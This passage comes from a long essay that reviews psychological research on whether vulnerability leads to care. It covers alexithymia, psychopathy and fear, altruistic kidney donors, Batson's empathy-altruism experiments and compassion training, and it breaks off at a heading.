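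Longer training does seem to increase empathy. Hu, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of mindfulness-based interventions on empathy*, pooled 13 studies and found an average gain of 0.37 standard deviations. Mindfulness courses usually teach people to attend to their breath and body, but they also teach them to relax and notice their thoughts. Participants also know the course is supposed to make them better people. The gain could therefore have little to do with interoception.

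A difficult childhood could also produce some of the correlations. In *Child Maltreatment and Alexithymia*, Ditzer, Wong and colleagues combined 99 samples with 36,141 people and found more alexithymia among adults who had been maltreated as children. If maltreatment also makes some people slower to help strangers, alexithymia and unhelpfulness will be correlated even if neither causes the other. Yet *A meta-analytic review of child maltreatment and interoception* (2025) covered 17 studies and found no consistent association between maltreatment and interoceptive accuracy, sensibility or awareness. People with a history of maltreatment, particularly emotional maltreatment, did trust their bodies' signals less. They may sense their bodies about as well as anyone and still doubt what they sense, though the null result for accuracy depends on how well the heartbeat tests measure it.

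### Having needs and knowing about them

People in these studies had the same basic needs but differed in how well they could sense or describe them. If access to one's feelings does affect care, then having needs is not enough to make an agent care, and a machine would also have to represent its own needs in some usable way. The evidence that access affects care is modest. People with alexithymia may help somewhat less, but the physicians who had it reported nearly as much concern for others as their colleagues did.

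These findings don't show that an agent could care without any access to its own feelings, because people with alexithymia still have some access to theirs. A man who can't name his hunger still makes a sandwich because of it, and his feelings about other people could guide what he does in the same way.

Engineers could easily build a machine that senses its own internal state accurately. A phone measures its battery level to within a few percent, far more accurately than most people can sense their own heartbeat, but it doesn't care about anyone.

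## Psychopaths and people who give a kidney to a stranger

A violent offender with psychopathy has the same basic bodily needs as a woman who gives a kidney to a stranger, but he cares far less about other people.

People who think needs lead to care can reply that psychopaths and kidney donors don't feel their needs in the same way. The main candidate for the difference is fear. According to one popular theory, psychopaths feel unusually little fear and so hardly notice or mind it in others, while kidney donors are unusually sensitive to it.

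### How psychologists measure psychopathy

In prisons and courts, the standard measure of psychopathy is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or PCL-R. A trained rater interviews the person, reads their file and scores 20 items, such as lack of remorse and shallow emotion, as 0, 1 or 2. The total runs from 0 to 40, and North American researchers usually treat 30 or more as psychopathy. Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues (2021) point out in *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?* that courts and parole boards use these scores. Prisoners therefore have good reason to try to make a good impression in the interview.

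*The impact of psychopathic traits on anxiety-related behaviors* divides the items into two broad groups. One covers emotions and dealings with other people, including callousness and manipulation, and the other covers an impulsive, antisocial way of life. Two prisoners with the same total score can therefore differ in how much they care about anyone.

Outside prison, researchers mostly use questionnaires. *Psychopathy, pain, and pain empathy* (Alshukri, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) asked students how well statements such as "I'm better than everyone on almost everything" applied to them. A student who agrees with many of these statements may still be far below the prison cut-off. The traits seem to vary by degree, with no clear line between psychopaths and everyone else. *The risks of unconcern* notes that some apparently law-abiding people have high levels of them.

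Estimates of how common psychopathy is also vary. The University of Groningen's *People with psychopathy can empathize with others* (2013) puts it at 1% of the population and 10% of male prisoners. Deming and Koenigs's *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy* (2020) puts it at about a quarter of male prisoners.

Callousness and lack of empathy count toward a person's score on the psychopathy checklist, so it is unsurprising that people with high scores lack concern for others. Shallow emotion counts too, which makes it harder to test whether psychopaths don't care because they don't feel much.

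### Empathy on request

Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned 18 convicted offenders with psychopathy, whom the Dutch authorities took to a laboratory in Groningen, according to TherapyToronto's *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy*. Scans of violent psychopaths are unusual because high-security institutions rarely have good brain scanners and few justice systems will pay to transport the inmates.

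The men watched short clips in which one hand touched another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. The first time, the researchers told them to watch as they would a favourite film. The second time, they asked the men to try to feel what one of the people was feeling. Then a researcher touched each man's own hand in similar ways to find out which parts of his brain responded to the touch.

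During the first viewing, brain areas involved in movement, touch and emotion responded less in the psychopathic men than in a control group. When the men tried to empathize, the difference almost disappeared. Meffert and colleagues concluded that psychopaths can empathize but don't do it automatically. This could explain how a psychopath can charm a victim and then feel little while hurting her, though the researchers did not test whether psychopaths turn empathy on and off in daily life.

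With so few men, a difference may still exist even if the results barely show it. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* also describes interpretations based only on brain activity as somewhat speculative. A man can vividly imagine someone else being slapped without minding that it happened.

A larger study gave a less hopeful result. For *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned 121 male inmates, 37 of whom scored 30 or more on the PCL-R. The men looked at injuries and imagined them happening either to themselves or to someone else. The most psychopathic men's brains responded typically when they imagined their own pain but abnormally when they imagined another person's. While imagining another person's pain, men with more of the emotional and interpersonal traits of psychopathy had weaker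 responses in the insula and the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain that responds to threats, among other things.

The two studies used different pictures and instructions, so they don't directly contradict each other. But the idea that psychopaths have normal empathy whenever they are asked to empathize rests mostly on the smaller study.

Alshukri and colleagues also compared how people react to their own pain and to other people's. They screened 369 students for psychopathic traits and tested 49 adults from the top and bottom fifths. A machine pressed on each participant's fingernail with a force adjusted to cause moderate pain. The participants also saw pictures of injuries, such as a hand caught in a car door. Electrodes measured changes in sweating, which rises with arousal.

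The groups sweated about equally when the machine pressed on their own fingers, though the more psychopathic group reported somewhat less pain. The sweating measure was very inconsistent for painful pressure, with a reliability of 0.17 where 1 is perfect, so the researchers could easily have missed a difference. The more psychopathic group sweated much less at the pictures (d = 1.46) and rated the pain in them at 35 out of 100, compared with 57 in the other group. These results suggest that people with psychopathic traits react weakly to other people's pain, but it is unclear whether they react normally to their own.

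Smaller studies also point to a weak response to other people. *Reduced Multivoxel Pattern Similarity of Vicarious Neural Pain Responses in Psychopathy* (2020) reports that, among 21 volunteers, those with more psychopathic traits had less similar brain responses to their own pain and to pain they saw in others. But according to the Psychonomic Society's *Watching your brain wince*, the callous and impulsive sides of psychopathy were related in opposite ways to how men's brains responded to others' pain.

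A weak response to others' emotions doesn't necessarily make someone dangerous. *Aberrant motor contagion of emotions in psychopathy and high-functioning autism* compared 19 psychopathic offenders, 20 autistic men and 19 controls as they saw emotional faces and heard laughter and crying. Brain areas for movement and touch responded unusually in both the psychopathic and the autistic men, though the difference was larger and more general in the psychopaths. Yet autistic people aren't markedly violent. Psychopaths also don't always misread people. Yoder, Harenski and colleagues (2021) found in *Neural responses to morally laden interactions in female inmates with psychopathy* that women with more psychopathic traits were no less accurate in judging others' emotions.

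### Do psychopaths feel less fear?

David Lykken's experiments in 1957 started the low-fear theory of psychopathy. *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal* describes one in which he sounded a buzzer before giving people an electric shock. Most people soon start to sweat at the buzzer, but the psychopathic participants sweated less. In another experiment, people had to learn a long sequence of levers by trial and error, and some of the wrong levers gave a shock. The psychopathic participants learned the sequence about as well as the others but were worse at avoiding the shocks.

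Low fear could lead to callousness in two ways. A child who isn't afraid of punishment may not learn to feel bad at the thought of hitting his sister. Or a child who has rarely felt afraid may not recognise the fear in his sister's face, and so may see no reason to stop. The second explanation is closer to the claim about vulnerable machines, because in it people use their own feelings to understand and care about others.

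Much of the later work was consistent with Lykken's findings on bodily reactions. *Electrodermal reactivity in an aversive countdown task* summarizes studies in which psychopathic offenders sweated less while waiting for a shock or a loud noise. In *Deficient fear conditioning in psychopathy*, Veit, Konicar and colleagues (2013) taught 14 highly psychopathic violent offenders to associate certain faces with shocks. They attributed the men's weak fear learning to the emotional and interpersonal traits of psychopathy, but 14 men are too few to separate the effects of different traits with much confidence.

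Startle is harder to fake than an answer on a questionnaire. People blink at a sudden noise, and they blink harder if they are looking at something unpleasant. In *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy*, Buckels, Williams and colleagues (2023) measured these blinks in ordinary people by recording the activity of the muscle around the eye. Unpleasant sights strengthened the blink less in people with more psychopathic or sadistic traits.

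Psychopaths may also have trouble recognising fear. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* cites studies in which they were worse at identifying it in faces, bodies and voices. People with amygdala damage have similar difficulties, as well as weak startle responses and weak fear learning. This led many researchers to think that an underactive amygdala causes psychopathy.

Not every study finds that people with psychopathy have particular trouble with fearful faces. *Perception of emotional facial expressions in aggression and psychopathy* compared how quickly 21 offenders with psychopathy and 43 without it responded to faces with different expressions. The results were almost six times more likely if psychopathy made no difference to the effect of the expression than if it did. But the study tested speed, and someone might respond quickly to a frightened face without being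 able to name the emotion.

The most important objection is that these experiments don't measure what people usually mean by fear. In a review and meta-analysis, Hoppenbrouwers, Bulten and Brazil found that psychopaths have trouble detecting threats, but found little evidence that they feel less fear, according to Medical Xpress (2016). A psychopath walking home at night may not notice the footsteps behind him, but once he does, he may be as frightened as anyone.

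Inattention could explain some of the poor threat detection. A man who is concentrating on something else may ignore the buzzer, which would look like fearlessness in the sweat recordings. Some people with psychopathic traits may also seek out frightening things because they enjoy them, as other people enjoy horror films. They would then like fear more than most people do, but might feel just as much of it.

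So psychopaths probably do react less to threats in many experiments. It is uncertain whether they feel less afraid, partly because researchers have to ask them, and psychopaths lie a lot. The weak reactions may also have several causes, as *Emotional Processing in Incarcerated Men and Women* suggests about psychopaths' emotional problems in general.

### What the brain scans show

Brain scans have not consistently shown an underactive amygdala in psychopathy, as they should if that were the cause of low fear. Deming and Koenigs pooled 25 studies that had searched the whole brain for differences related to psychopathy. They expected less activity in the amygdala but found more. An earlier meta-analysis had found less, but Deming and Koenigs replicated none of its findings.

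This doesn't show that psychopaths have an overactive amygdala when they are afraid, because the average covered tasks ranging from judging faces to lying and looking at pictures of drugs. Deming and Koenigs also had to leave out 68 studies that examined only preselected brain regions. Those studies may be better at detecting a difference in a small structure like the amygdala, but researchers who look only where they expect a difference are also more likely to report a false one.

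The mixed tasks are only part of the problem. In *Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning*, Schultz, Balderston and colleagues (2016) tested fear learning directly and reported the opposite of what the theory predicts. But Lenzen, Donges and colleagues (2021) again found the amygdala effect that Deming and Koenigs had failed to replicate, in an exploratory meta-analysis called *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths*.

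The evidence that psychopaths' brains are structurally abnormal is also much less consistent than most reviews suggest. Jalava and colleagues counted 791 results in 38 studies of the size and shape of psychopaths' brains. About 64% were null, meaning they showed no significant difference. In 45 reviews of this research, only 9% of the reported results were null. Reviewers can't list everything, though, and a null result in a small study doesn't prove that a brain region is normal.

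### People who give a kidney to a stranger

About 4,000 people in the United States and more than 1,000 in the United Kingdom gave a kidney to a stranger between 2001 and 2022, according to *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*. Donors have major surgery and often never meet the recipient, so their donations are hard to explain as a way to look generous or get a favour back.

Abigail Marsh, a psychologist at Georgetown University, had studied children with psychopathic traits and wondered whether people who give a kidney to a stranger were their opposite. Her study with colleagues, *Neural and cognitive characteristics of extraordinary altruists* (2014), compared 19 of these donors with 20 people who had never donated an organ. The donors' right amygdala was larger and responded more to frightened faces, and they were relatively better at recognising fear, according to Georgetown University Medical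 Center's *Brain Structure of Kidney Donors May Make Them More Altruistic*. MPR News' *The biology of altruism* (2014) reports that most of the tests found no difference between the two groups' brains. When researchers run many tests on 39 people, one or two can easily come out positive by chance, though Marsh had reasons to look at the amygdala in particular.

Her laboratory next tested whether donors' brains respond to a stranger's pain as they do to their own. *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress* (O'Connell, Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues, 2019) analysed scans of 25 donors and 27 controls. Each participant briefly met a woman and then watched a live video of her hand as a machine pressed painfully on her thumbnail. A tone warned of the pain 6 to 15 seconds in advance, so the researchers could separate the fearful wait from the pain itself. Later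 the participants went through the same procedure themselves.

The researchers trained a program to tell from someone's brain activity whether they were in pain, then tested whether it could also tell when they were watching the woman in pain. The better it did, the more alike the two patterns were. In parts of the insula and cingulate cortex, the patterns were more alike in donors than in controls. Donors' brain activity was also more alike between fearfully anticipating pain themselves and watching the woman anticipate it.

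The researchers then asked the participants to imagine how the woman felt and had them watch her again. This removed the difference for pain but not for fear. As in Meffert's experiment, more and less caring people seem to differ partly in whether they empathize without being asked.

The participants' own ratings don't fit the theory well. Donors rated the woman's pain about the same as controls did, and her fear no higher. They also reported no more fear than controls while waiting for their own pain. Donors needed an average of 40 pounds per square inch of pressure before they called it "slightly intense", compared with 26 for controls. O'Connell and colleagues hadn't expected this and warn that they didn't design the test to compare sensitivity to pain. Having had surgery may also have changed how donors rate pain. Still, donors didn't seem more sensitive to their own pain than controls.

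Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023) then looked beyond kidney donors to strangers' donors of other kinds and to people who had risked their lives. For *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations*, they gave questionnaires to 347 extraordinary altruists and 207 controls. The altruists were:

| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| Kidney donors to a stranger | 132 |
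| Kidney donors to a specific person | 68 |
| Bone marrow or stem cell donors | 55 |
| Humanitarian aid workers | 53 |
| Heroic rescuers | 27 |
| Liver donors | 12 |

The altruists differed from the controls most consistently in honesty-humility, which roughly means not wanting to gain at others' expense. Five of the six groups scored higher on it, and the exception was the tiny group of liver donors. Four groups also reported less personal distress in emergencies. The altruists didn't stand out for boldness or report more empathic concern.

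It isn't very surprising that unselfish people do unselfish things. More useful is a task that 217 of the altruists and 58 controls did, in which they chose between keeping money and giving it up for someone else. They imagined a list of the 100 people closest to them, from a best friend or relative at number 1 to someone they might barely recognise at number 100. The researchers described their choices with this equation:

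v = V₀ ÷ (1 + kN)

Here v is how much a person would give up for someone at position N, V₀ is what they would give up if distance didn't matter, and k is how quickly their generosity falls with distance. People who had given a kidney to a stranger had an estimated k about a quarter of the controls' value. Suppose two people both have a V₀ of $85, but one has a k of 0.06 and the other a k of 0.015. They would give up almost the same amount for their best friends, but for person 100 the first would give up about $12 and the second $34.

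Donors seem to differ from other people mainly in how much they value those who are far from them. Their moral outlook is otherwise fairly ordinary. In *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022) compared 61 donors with 58 controls. The donors were more concerned about harm but not about any of the other moral principles tested, and the groups did not differ in their basic values.

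### From psychopaths to donors on one scale

Marsh places psychopaths and extreme altruists at opposite ends of a "caring continuum", as Georgetown University's *The neuroscience behind superhuman acts of generosity* explains. *The neurodevelopmental precursors of altruistic behavior in infancy* describes a version based on sensitivity to frightened faces, with psychopaths below average and kidney donors above average.

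People vary in how much they care, and most fall somewhere between a psychopath and a kidney donor. It is much less certain that fear sensitivity explains where they fall. The term can mean how easily someone gets frightened or how strongly they respond when someone else is frightened. The low-fear theory of psychopathy is mainly about the first, while the donor studies support only the second, so they don't place psychopaths and donors on a single scale.

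The donor samples are also small and unusual. Marsh told National Geographic (2018) that she had expected to struggle to find donors, but so many emailed her that she had enough within days. People who volunteer that eagerly for a brain scan may differ from other donors. Transplant centres also select donors for their health, and if they turn away people who seem too anxious, that alone could make donors look calm. In the 2019 study, the researchers excluded controls who had shown interest in becoming donors, which would exaggerate the difference between the groups.

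The findings are less independent than the number of papers suggests. Marsh's laboratory produced almost all of them, and the 2019 analysis used mostly the same scans as a 2018 paper that had already reported more overlap between donors' responses to their own pain and to pain they observed. All the donors had also given a kidney before they were tested, so the experience might have changed how they respond to frightened or suffering people.

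Even the best measures don't fully separate the groups. When Rhoads and colleagues combined several of them, a program given one random altruist and one random control could pick out the altruist about 76% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Many ordinary people score much like kidney donors on these tests but haven't donated a kidney.

### Could low fear rescue the claim?

The claim that needs lead to care could still be true despite psychopathy if psychopaths lacked some part of ordinary vulnerability, most obviously fear. In *Getting Psychopaths to Empathize*, Yandell describes the broader idea that psychopaths are callous because they can't feel emotions themselves.

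But a fearless man is still vulnerable. He may even be more likely than other people to get hurt, because he doesn't notice danger in time. Someone defending the claim can redefine "vulnerability" to include feeling fear, but then the claim is no longer about having needs. And if the only sign that someone lacks the right kind of vulnerability is that he doesn't care about others, the claim is true by definition, and no psychopath could count against it.

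To avoid this, defenders would have to measure people's own fear separately from their callousness and show that fear predicts concern. The prediction should hold for people who are fearless for other reasons. Rhoads and colleagues tested a small group of BASE jumpers, who parachute from cliffs and buildings. The jumpers scored low on emotionality, a trait that includes fearfulness, but higher than average on agreeableness and about average on honesty-humility. People with amygdala damage can also have very little fear without becoming psychopaths. The best-known patient, a woman known as S.M., walked through a haunted house without fear, and researchers describe her as friendly.

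Stronger evidence for the reply could come from following children over time. *The anatomy of empathy* notes that psychiatrists identify callous traits in some children with severe behaviour problems, under the label "limited prosocial emotions". The reply would be supported if low fear in toddlers predicted later callousness, and if children who became more fearful also became more caring. Even then, low fear would probably not be the whole explanation, because callous traits sometimes follow maltreatment.

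So far, the reply has only modest support. Psychopaths seem to react less to threats, which may contribute to their lack of concern. But they may feel as much fear as other people once they notice a threat, and they responded fairly normally to their own pain, real or imagined. Kidney donors feared their own pain no more than controls did.

Even if the reply is right, care would require a normal capacity for fear as well as needs, so psychopathy would still count against the claim that needs are enough. Meffert's results suggest that adding fear might not be enough either. Her participants could apparently represent what another person felt when she asked them to, but they didn't do it on their own.

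If a defender answers that psychopathy is a disorder, and that a normal agent with needs would still come to care, "normal" has to include whatever in other people's brains or upbringing makes them care. Those are the other conditions that the contributing reading allows for.

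## When another's suffering makes people withdraw instead of help

Rhoads and colleagues studied groups of extraordinary altruists, such as people who had given a kidney to a stranger. Most of these groups reported less personal distress than ordinary people did. This finding fits poorly with the idea that people help because they share others' pain. Someone upset by another person's suffering can leave instead of helping, as the man in the café could have done by moving to another table.

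### Elaine and the electric shocks

The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues tested this in *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981). They told 44 female students that they would watch another student, Elaine, work under unpleasant conditions. The students then saw a recording of Elaine acting, which they believed was live video. She tried to remember numbers while apparently receiving electric shocks at random moments. After two trials she appeared to be suffering, and she explained that she had once been thrown from a horse onto an electric fence. The experimenter then asked the participant whether she would take Elaine's place for some or all of the remaining trials.

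A participant who mainly wanted to stop feeling upset could either take the shocks or stop watching, but one who wanted Elaine to be better off had to take the shocks, because Elaine would keep suffering after the participant left. So the researchers varied how easy it was to leave. Half the participants had to watch only the first two trials and could leave as soon as they refused to take the shocks, while the other half had to watch all ten.

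The researchers also varied how much empathy the participants felt. Each participant read a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. For half of them, Elaine's answers closely matched their own, which should have made them feel more empathy for her. For the rest, her answers were very different.

If empathy only makes people more upset, being able to leave easily should reduce helping among everyone, but if empathy makes them want Elaine to be better off, it should reduce helping only among people who feel little empathy. Batson expected helping to be rare in only one of the four groups, the women who felt little empathy for Elaine and could easily leave.

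A second experiment, with 48 women, used a placebo pill to separate distress from concern. The researchers told half the women that the pill would make them feel warm and sensitive, so these women could attribute any tender feelings to the pill and conclude that Elaine had mainly upset them. They told the other half that the pill would make them uneasy, so these women could attribute their distress to the pill and conclude that they mainly felt concern for Elaine.

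The table gives the share of women who agreed to take at least some of the shocks.

| Participants | Leaving was easy | Leaving was hard |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: Elaine seemed unlike them | 18% | 64% |
| Experiment 1: Elaine seemed like them | 91% | 82% |
| Experiment 2: felt mainly distress | 33% | 75% |
| Experiment 2: felt mainly concern | 83% | 58% |

In both experiments, the women with low empathy or mainly distress usually left if they could, while the others usually helped even when they were free to leave. Each group had only 11 or 12 women, so the 18% is two people. The drop from 83% to 58% among the concerned women is three people and could easily be chance.

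The distressed women's behaviour makes sense if they were looking for the easiest way to relieve their own distress. Such a woman gets about the same relief whether Elaine stops suffering or she stops seeing Elaine suffer. Leaving is easier than taking painful shocks, since it involves only an awkward goodbye. If she has to watch all ten trials, she can't get relief by leaving, so helping becomes much more attractive.

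Personal distress can therefore be a strong motive to help someone you can't get away from. According to Open Textbooks, distressed participants in a 1983 follow-up who had to keep watching were more likely to help than empathic ones. This may also explain the result of Hartmann's handgrip experiment, in which participants couldn't leave and those who felt less discomfort at their partner's pain helped less.

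Concern doesn't always lead people to help. In another of the 1983 studies, Batson's group made helping more unpleasant by describing the shocks as clearly painful. Even people who reported mostly concern then tended to leave if they could.

### Did they help for Elaine's sake?

Batson concluded that empathic concern produces real altruism, a wish to benefit someone else for that person's sake. His critics looked for a selfish motive that could produce the same results. In-Mind's *Altruism* gives the example of a soldier who dives on a grenade to escape the guilt he would feel if his comrades died. A woman who liked Elaine might likewise have helped because she knew she would feel terrible all evening if she left.

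Stocks, Lishner and Decker (2009) examined part of this objection in *Altruism or psychological escape*. People can leave a room and still think about what they saw there, so the researchers varied how easily participants expected to stop thinking about the victim. Participants who felt more empathy helped more, even when they expected to stop thinking about the victim easily. The first of the two experiments also suggested that wanting to escape the thought of someone's suffering may be a separate motive for helping.

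Batson's group tested many other selfish motives, including fear of disapproval, guilt, shame, sadness and the hope of sharing the victim's joy. They usually found that the motive they tested couldn't explain the help. In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), Cialdini, Brown and colleagues accepted this evidence as credible but objected to testing the motives one at a time. If guilt doesn't explain helping in one experiment and sadness doesn't explain it in another, sadness could still explain the helping in the first and guilt in the second.

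Cialdini and colleagues also proposed a different motive for helping. When people take someone's perspective or feel close to them, they may come to see part of themselves in that person, so helping the other is partly helping themselves. The researchers called this sense of overlap "oneness". They avoided calling it selfish, because the distinction between selfish and selfless no longer holds if the self includes someone else. They also noted that friendship, similarity and familiarity are signs that two people may share genes. Batson had used similarity, through the matching questionnaire, to make participants feel for Elaine.

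In the first of three studies, 90 students each thought about a near stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a family member and imagined that this person had just been evicted. They chose one of seven kinds of help, ranging from none to letting the person live with them rent-free. They also rated their feelings, picked one of seven pairs of circles, which overlapped to different degrees, to represent the relationship, and said how readily they would use "we" for themselves and the other person.

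The average help for a near stranger fell between handing over an apartment guide and spending a few hours driving the person around. For a family member, it fell between offering a place to stay until they found a home and offering free rent. Helping correlated with empathic concern at 0.45 and with oneness at 0.76. Once the researchers took oneness into account, concern explained less than 1% of the differences in helping, while oneness explained 30%. They found the same pattern when the need involved orphaned children or a phone call, and when they looked only at near strangers.

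The main weakness of these studies is that nobody had to help anyone. Students who were asked whether they would house a homeless brother may have said what people are supposed to do for brothers. The circles and the word "we" may also measure only how close a relationship is. A woman can feel very close to her sister and still know which of them has been evicted. The result for near strangers is partial evidence against this explanation, but some people may have felt closer than others there too.

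Batson and colleagues (1997) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Is empathy-induced helping due to self-other merging?* Participants heard about a young woman in need who attended either their own university or a rival one. The researchers asked half of them to imagine her feelings and the other half to stay objective. Participants who felt more empathy were more willing to help, whichever university she attended, and none of three measures of merging explained the relation.

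Cialdini's group, including Sagarin and Lewis, responded in *Does empathy lead to anything more than superficial helping?* that Batson's team hadn't measured the alternative explanations well enough or ruled them all out at once. They used new data and reanalyses to argue that self-other overlap explains why empathy goes with help that demands a lot of the helper, and that empathy alone leads to superficial help at best.

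The dispute is still open, and some of the older evidence is now less certain. McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024), in *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation*, repeated a 1986 experiment from Batson's side with 280 undergraduates. They varied whether participants took a lonely stranger's perspective and whether they believed their decision would stay anonymous. Neither significantly affected helping. Participants who felt more empathy did help more, but this is only a correlation. McCauley and colleagues call the replication partially successful.

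Who is right about altruism matters less for the claim about vulnerable machines. Both sides treat personal distress as a wish for one's own relief, but they disagree about what else motivates people who help when they could leave. If Cialdini is right, these people are motivated by a sense that the other person is part of themselves, which is closer to homeostatic coupling than to merely having needs.

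### Training people to share suffering

Tania Singer's laboratory wanted to know whether people could learn to respond to suffering without becoming distressed. Her 2025 review, *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, describes early scans of Matthieu Ricard, a Buddhist monk. Ricard thought about neglected children in an orphanage he had seen in a documentary. When he only shared their pain, he became very distressed, and his insula and mid-cingulate cortex responded as they usually do in studies of empathy for pain. When he practised compassion, he reported warmth and a wish to relieve their suffering, and brain regions associated with reward became active instead.

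Results from one monk with decades of practice are weak evidence about other people. For *Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training* (2014), Klimecki, Singer and colleagues trained 25 women who had never meditated. The women first took a six-hour course in sharing others' feelings, with practice at home, and later a similar course in compassion. A control group of 28 women took two courses in memory techniques. The researchers scanned the brains of both groups while the women watched videos of people suffering.

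After the empathy course, the women felt worse while watching the videos, and their insula and mid-cingulate cortex responded more. The memory course had no such effect. After the compassion course, their negative feelings fell and their positive feelings rose. Activity increased in a separate set of regions, including the ventral striatum and the medial orbitofrontal cortex, which respond to rewards and affection, among other things.

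The experiment shows that a day's instruction and some practice can make people more upset by others' suffering. It is weaker evidence that compassion training solves the problem. Every woman in the trained group took the empathy course first, so some of the later improvement could have come from getting used to the exercises or the videos. An earlier study by Klimecki, Leiberg and colleagues, *Functional Neural Plasticity and Associated Changes in Positive Affect After Compassion Training* (2013), partly addresses this concern. It compared compassion training with memory training and also found activity in brain regions linked to positive feelings and affection.

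*A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes* points out that the researchers also didn't assign the women to the groups at random. The amount of practice wasn't related to any of the results. The women knew what the courses were supposed to teach them to feel, which may have influenced their ratings.

A much longer study, the ReSource project, involved 332 people who were new to meditation. One group only took the tests, and the others trained for up to nine months in separate three-month modules on attention, compassion and taking others' perspectives. *Differential benefits of mental training types* reports that compassion ratings rose most after the compassion module, but the effect depended on when people took it. It was clearest in a group that had done the attention module but not yet the perspective-taking one. People who started with the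 compassion module did not clearly improve more than an untrained group.

### Does compassion make people help?

Someone could learn to feel warm and calm around a person who is suffering and still do nothing to help. Weng, Fox and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Compassion in Altruistic Helping and Punishment Behavior*, measured what people did with their own money. Their game had three anonymous players. The first had 100 points and could share any number with the second, who had none. The third watched this and had 50 points to keep or spend. In one version, each point the third player spent gave the second player two points. In the other, each point spent took two points from the first player. Ten points were worth a dollar, so in the first version the third player could respond to a stingy split by spending $2 to give the second player $4.

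Among people who saw an unfair split, those who described themselves as more compassionate gave more to the victim. They were no more likely to punish the person who had been unfair, and when they did punish, they took less from that person. Weng and colleagues then gave some people two weeks of online compassion training and trained others in reappraisal, which means rethinking an upsetting event to make it less upsetting. The compassion group gave more to the victim, and the two groups punished about equally.

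Reappraisal is a useful comparison because it also teaches people to manage their distress. If compassion training worked only by making people less upset, we would have less reason to expect the compassion group to give more than the reappraisal group. Still, the most anyone could give up was $5, and a short course that increases giving in a game may not make someone visit a sick neighbour every week.

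It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from compassion itself. Weng and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were more likely to help an injured stranger after eight weeks of either compassion training or ordinary mindfulness training. People who take a compassion course may also act kindly because they think the researchers expect it.

*Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others* (Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues, 2021) tested the role of such expectations. For four weeks, 21 people practised compassion meditation with an app. Another 18 used a salt-water nasal spray that they believed contained oxytocin, a hormone the researchers had told them would increase compassion. Both groups also listened to daily stories about people who were suffering. A third group of 18 only listened to the stories.

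Meditation increased the medial orbitofrontal cortex's response to suffering more than listening to the stories did. The difference from the fake oxytocin group appeared only with a more lenient statistical test, and Ashar and colleagues concluded that placebo effects explain part of the change. They recruited only people interested in meditation and willing to donate some of their earnings, so the results may not apply to people with no interest in either.

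### Burnout in care workers

Like the women who had to watch all ten trials, a nurse on a cancer ward can't leave whenever someone is in pain. Often she can't stop the pain either. If she shares the pain, she may get relief only by becoming detached, spending less time with the patients who upset her most, or quitting.

Singer argues in her review that this kind of distress partly explains the high rates of burnout in health care and education. People often call the resulting exhaustion "compassion fatigue", but Singer prefers "empathic distress fatigue" because compassion seems to make people more resilient. The survey of physicians with alexithymia also gives some reason to distinguish distress from concern.

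Distress is probably not the only cause of burnout. Night shifts and staff shortages also exhaust people, and an exhausted nurse may be more easily upset, so a correlation between distress and burnout wouldn't show which causes the other. Ashar and colleagues cite evidence that compassion programmes reduce burnout in medical staff. That fits Singer's account, but a programme could also help by giving staff a break and some company.

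### Four ways to end a shared feeling

An agent that suffers when someone else suffers can end its own suffering by helping or by leaving. When Batson gave women who felt this distress the chance to leave, most of them did.

An agent that can't leave can still look away, as people do when they change the channel during a charity advert that shows a starving child. Compassion training may make looking easier. In *Visual Attention to Suffering After Compassion Training*, people whose gaze shifted more towards suffering after the training tended to have weaker responses in the insula and nearby regions. After reappraisal training, the opposite was true. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some people learned to look at suffering without becoming as upset by it.

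The agent can also reduce its own distress without helping. It can dull its response, as acetaminophen seems to do to people's empathy for pain, or it can stop the other from showing distress. A father who can't bear his son's crying may be able to stop it by comforting him or by shouting at him to be quiet, but shouting isn't good for the boy.

Sharing the boy's distress gives the father a reason to stop the noise but doesn't determine how he does it. His choice depends on how hard each option is for him and on whether he also wants his son to be all right. A machine that shared its owner's distress would have the same options, and it might have an easier way to turn down the signal. Its designers would have to make helping more attractive than any other way of getting relief, or give the machine a separate concern for how its owner is doing.

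## Survivors of abuse, disaster and war

All humans are vulnerable, but some have felt it far more than others. A woman who loses her home in a flood learns what it is like to be cold, frightened and dependent on strangers. If vulnerability leads people to care, she should come to care more about others than someone whose life has gone smoothly does.

Psychologists who studied victims used to look mainly for damage, such as aggression or trouble functioning. *Altruism Born of Suffering* (Staub and Vollhardt, 2008) drew attention to victims who went on to help others. Some of its evidence came from anecdotes and case studies, which show that this happens but not how often.

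### What has to go right

Staub and Vollhardt proposed that whether victims turn to helping depends on more than their suffering. In their account, victims are more likely to help if they have had a chance to heal and have come to understand why the perpetrators acted as they did. It should also matter whether they received or gave help, whether other people cared for them, and whether they had good role models.

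Researchers can test this version of the claim, in which vulnerability is one of several contributors to care, because it specifies the other conditions in advance. But most of those conditions are ways of being treated well. A girl who gets help, affection and good examples might grow up kind even if nothing terrible happens to her. To show that suffering adds something, researchers would have to compare girls who suffered with girls who had the same support and easier lives.

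The hopeful theory is that suffering makes people more willing to help others, including strangers. *Inclusive altruism born of suffering* (Vollhardt and Staub, 2011) reported two studies in which people who had suffered were more likely to help disadvantaged groups other than their own. The suffering included natural disasters and harm by other people, and the help included long-term volunteering and disaster aid.

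### Past hardship and compassion

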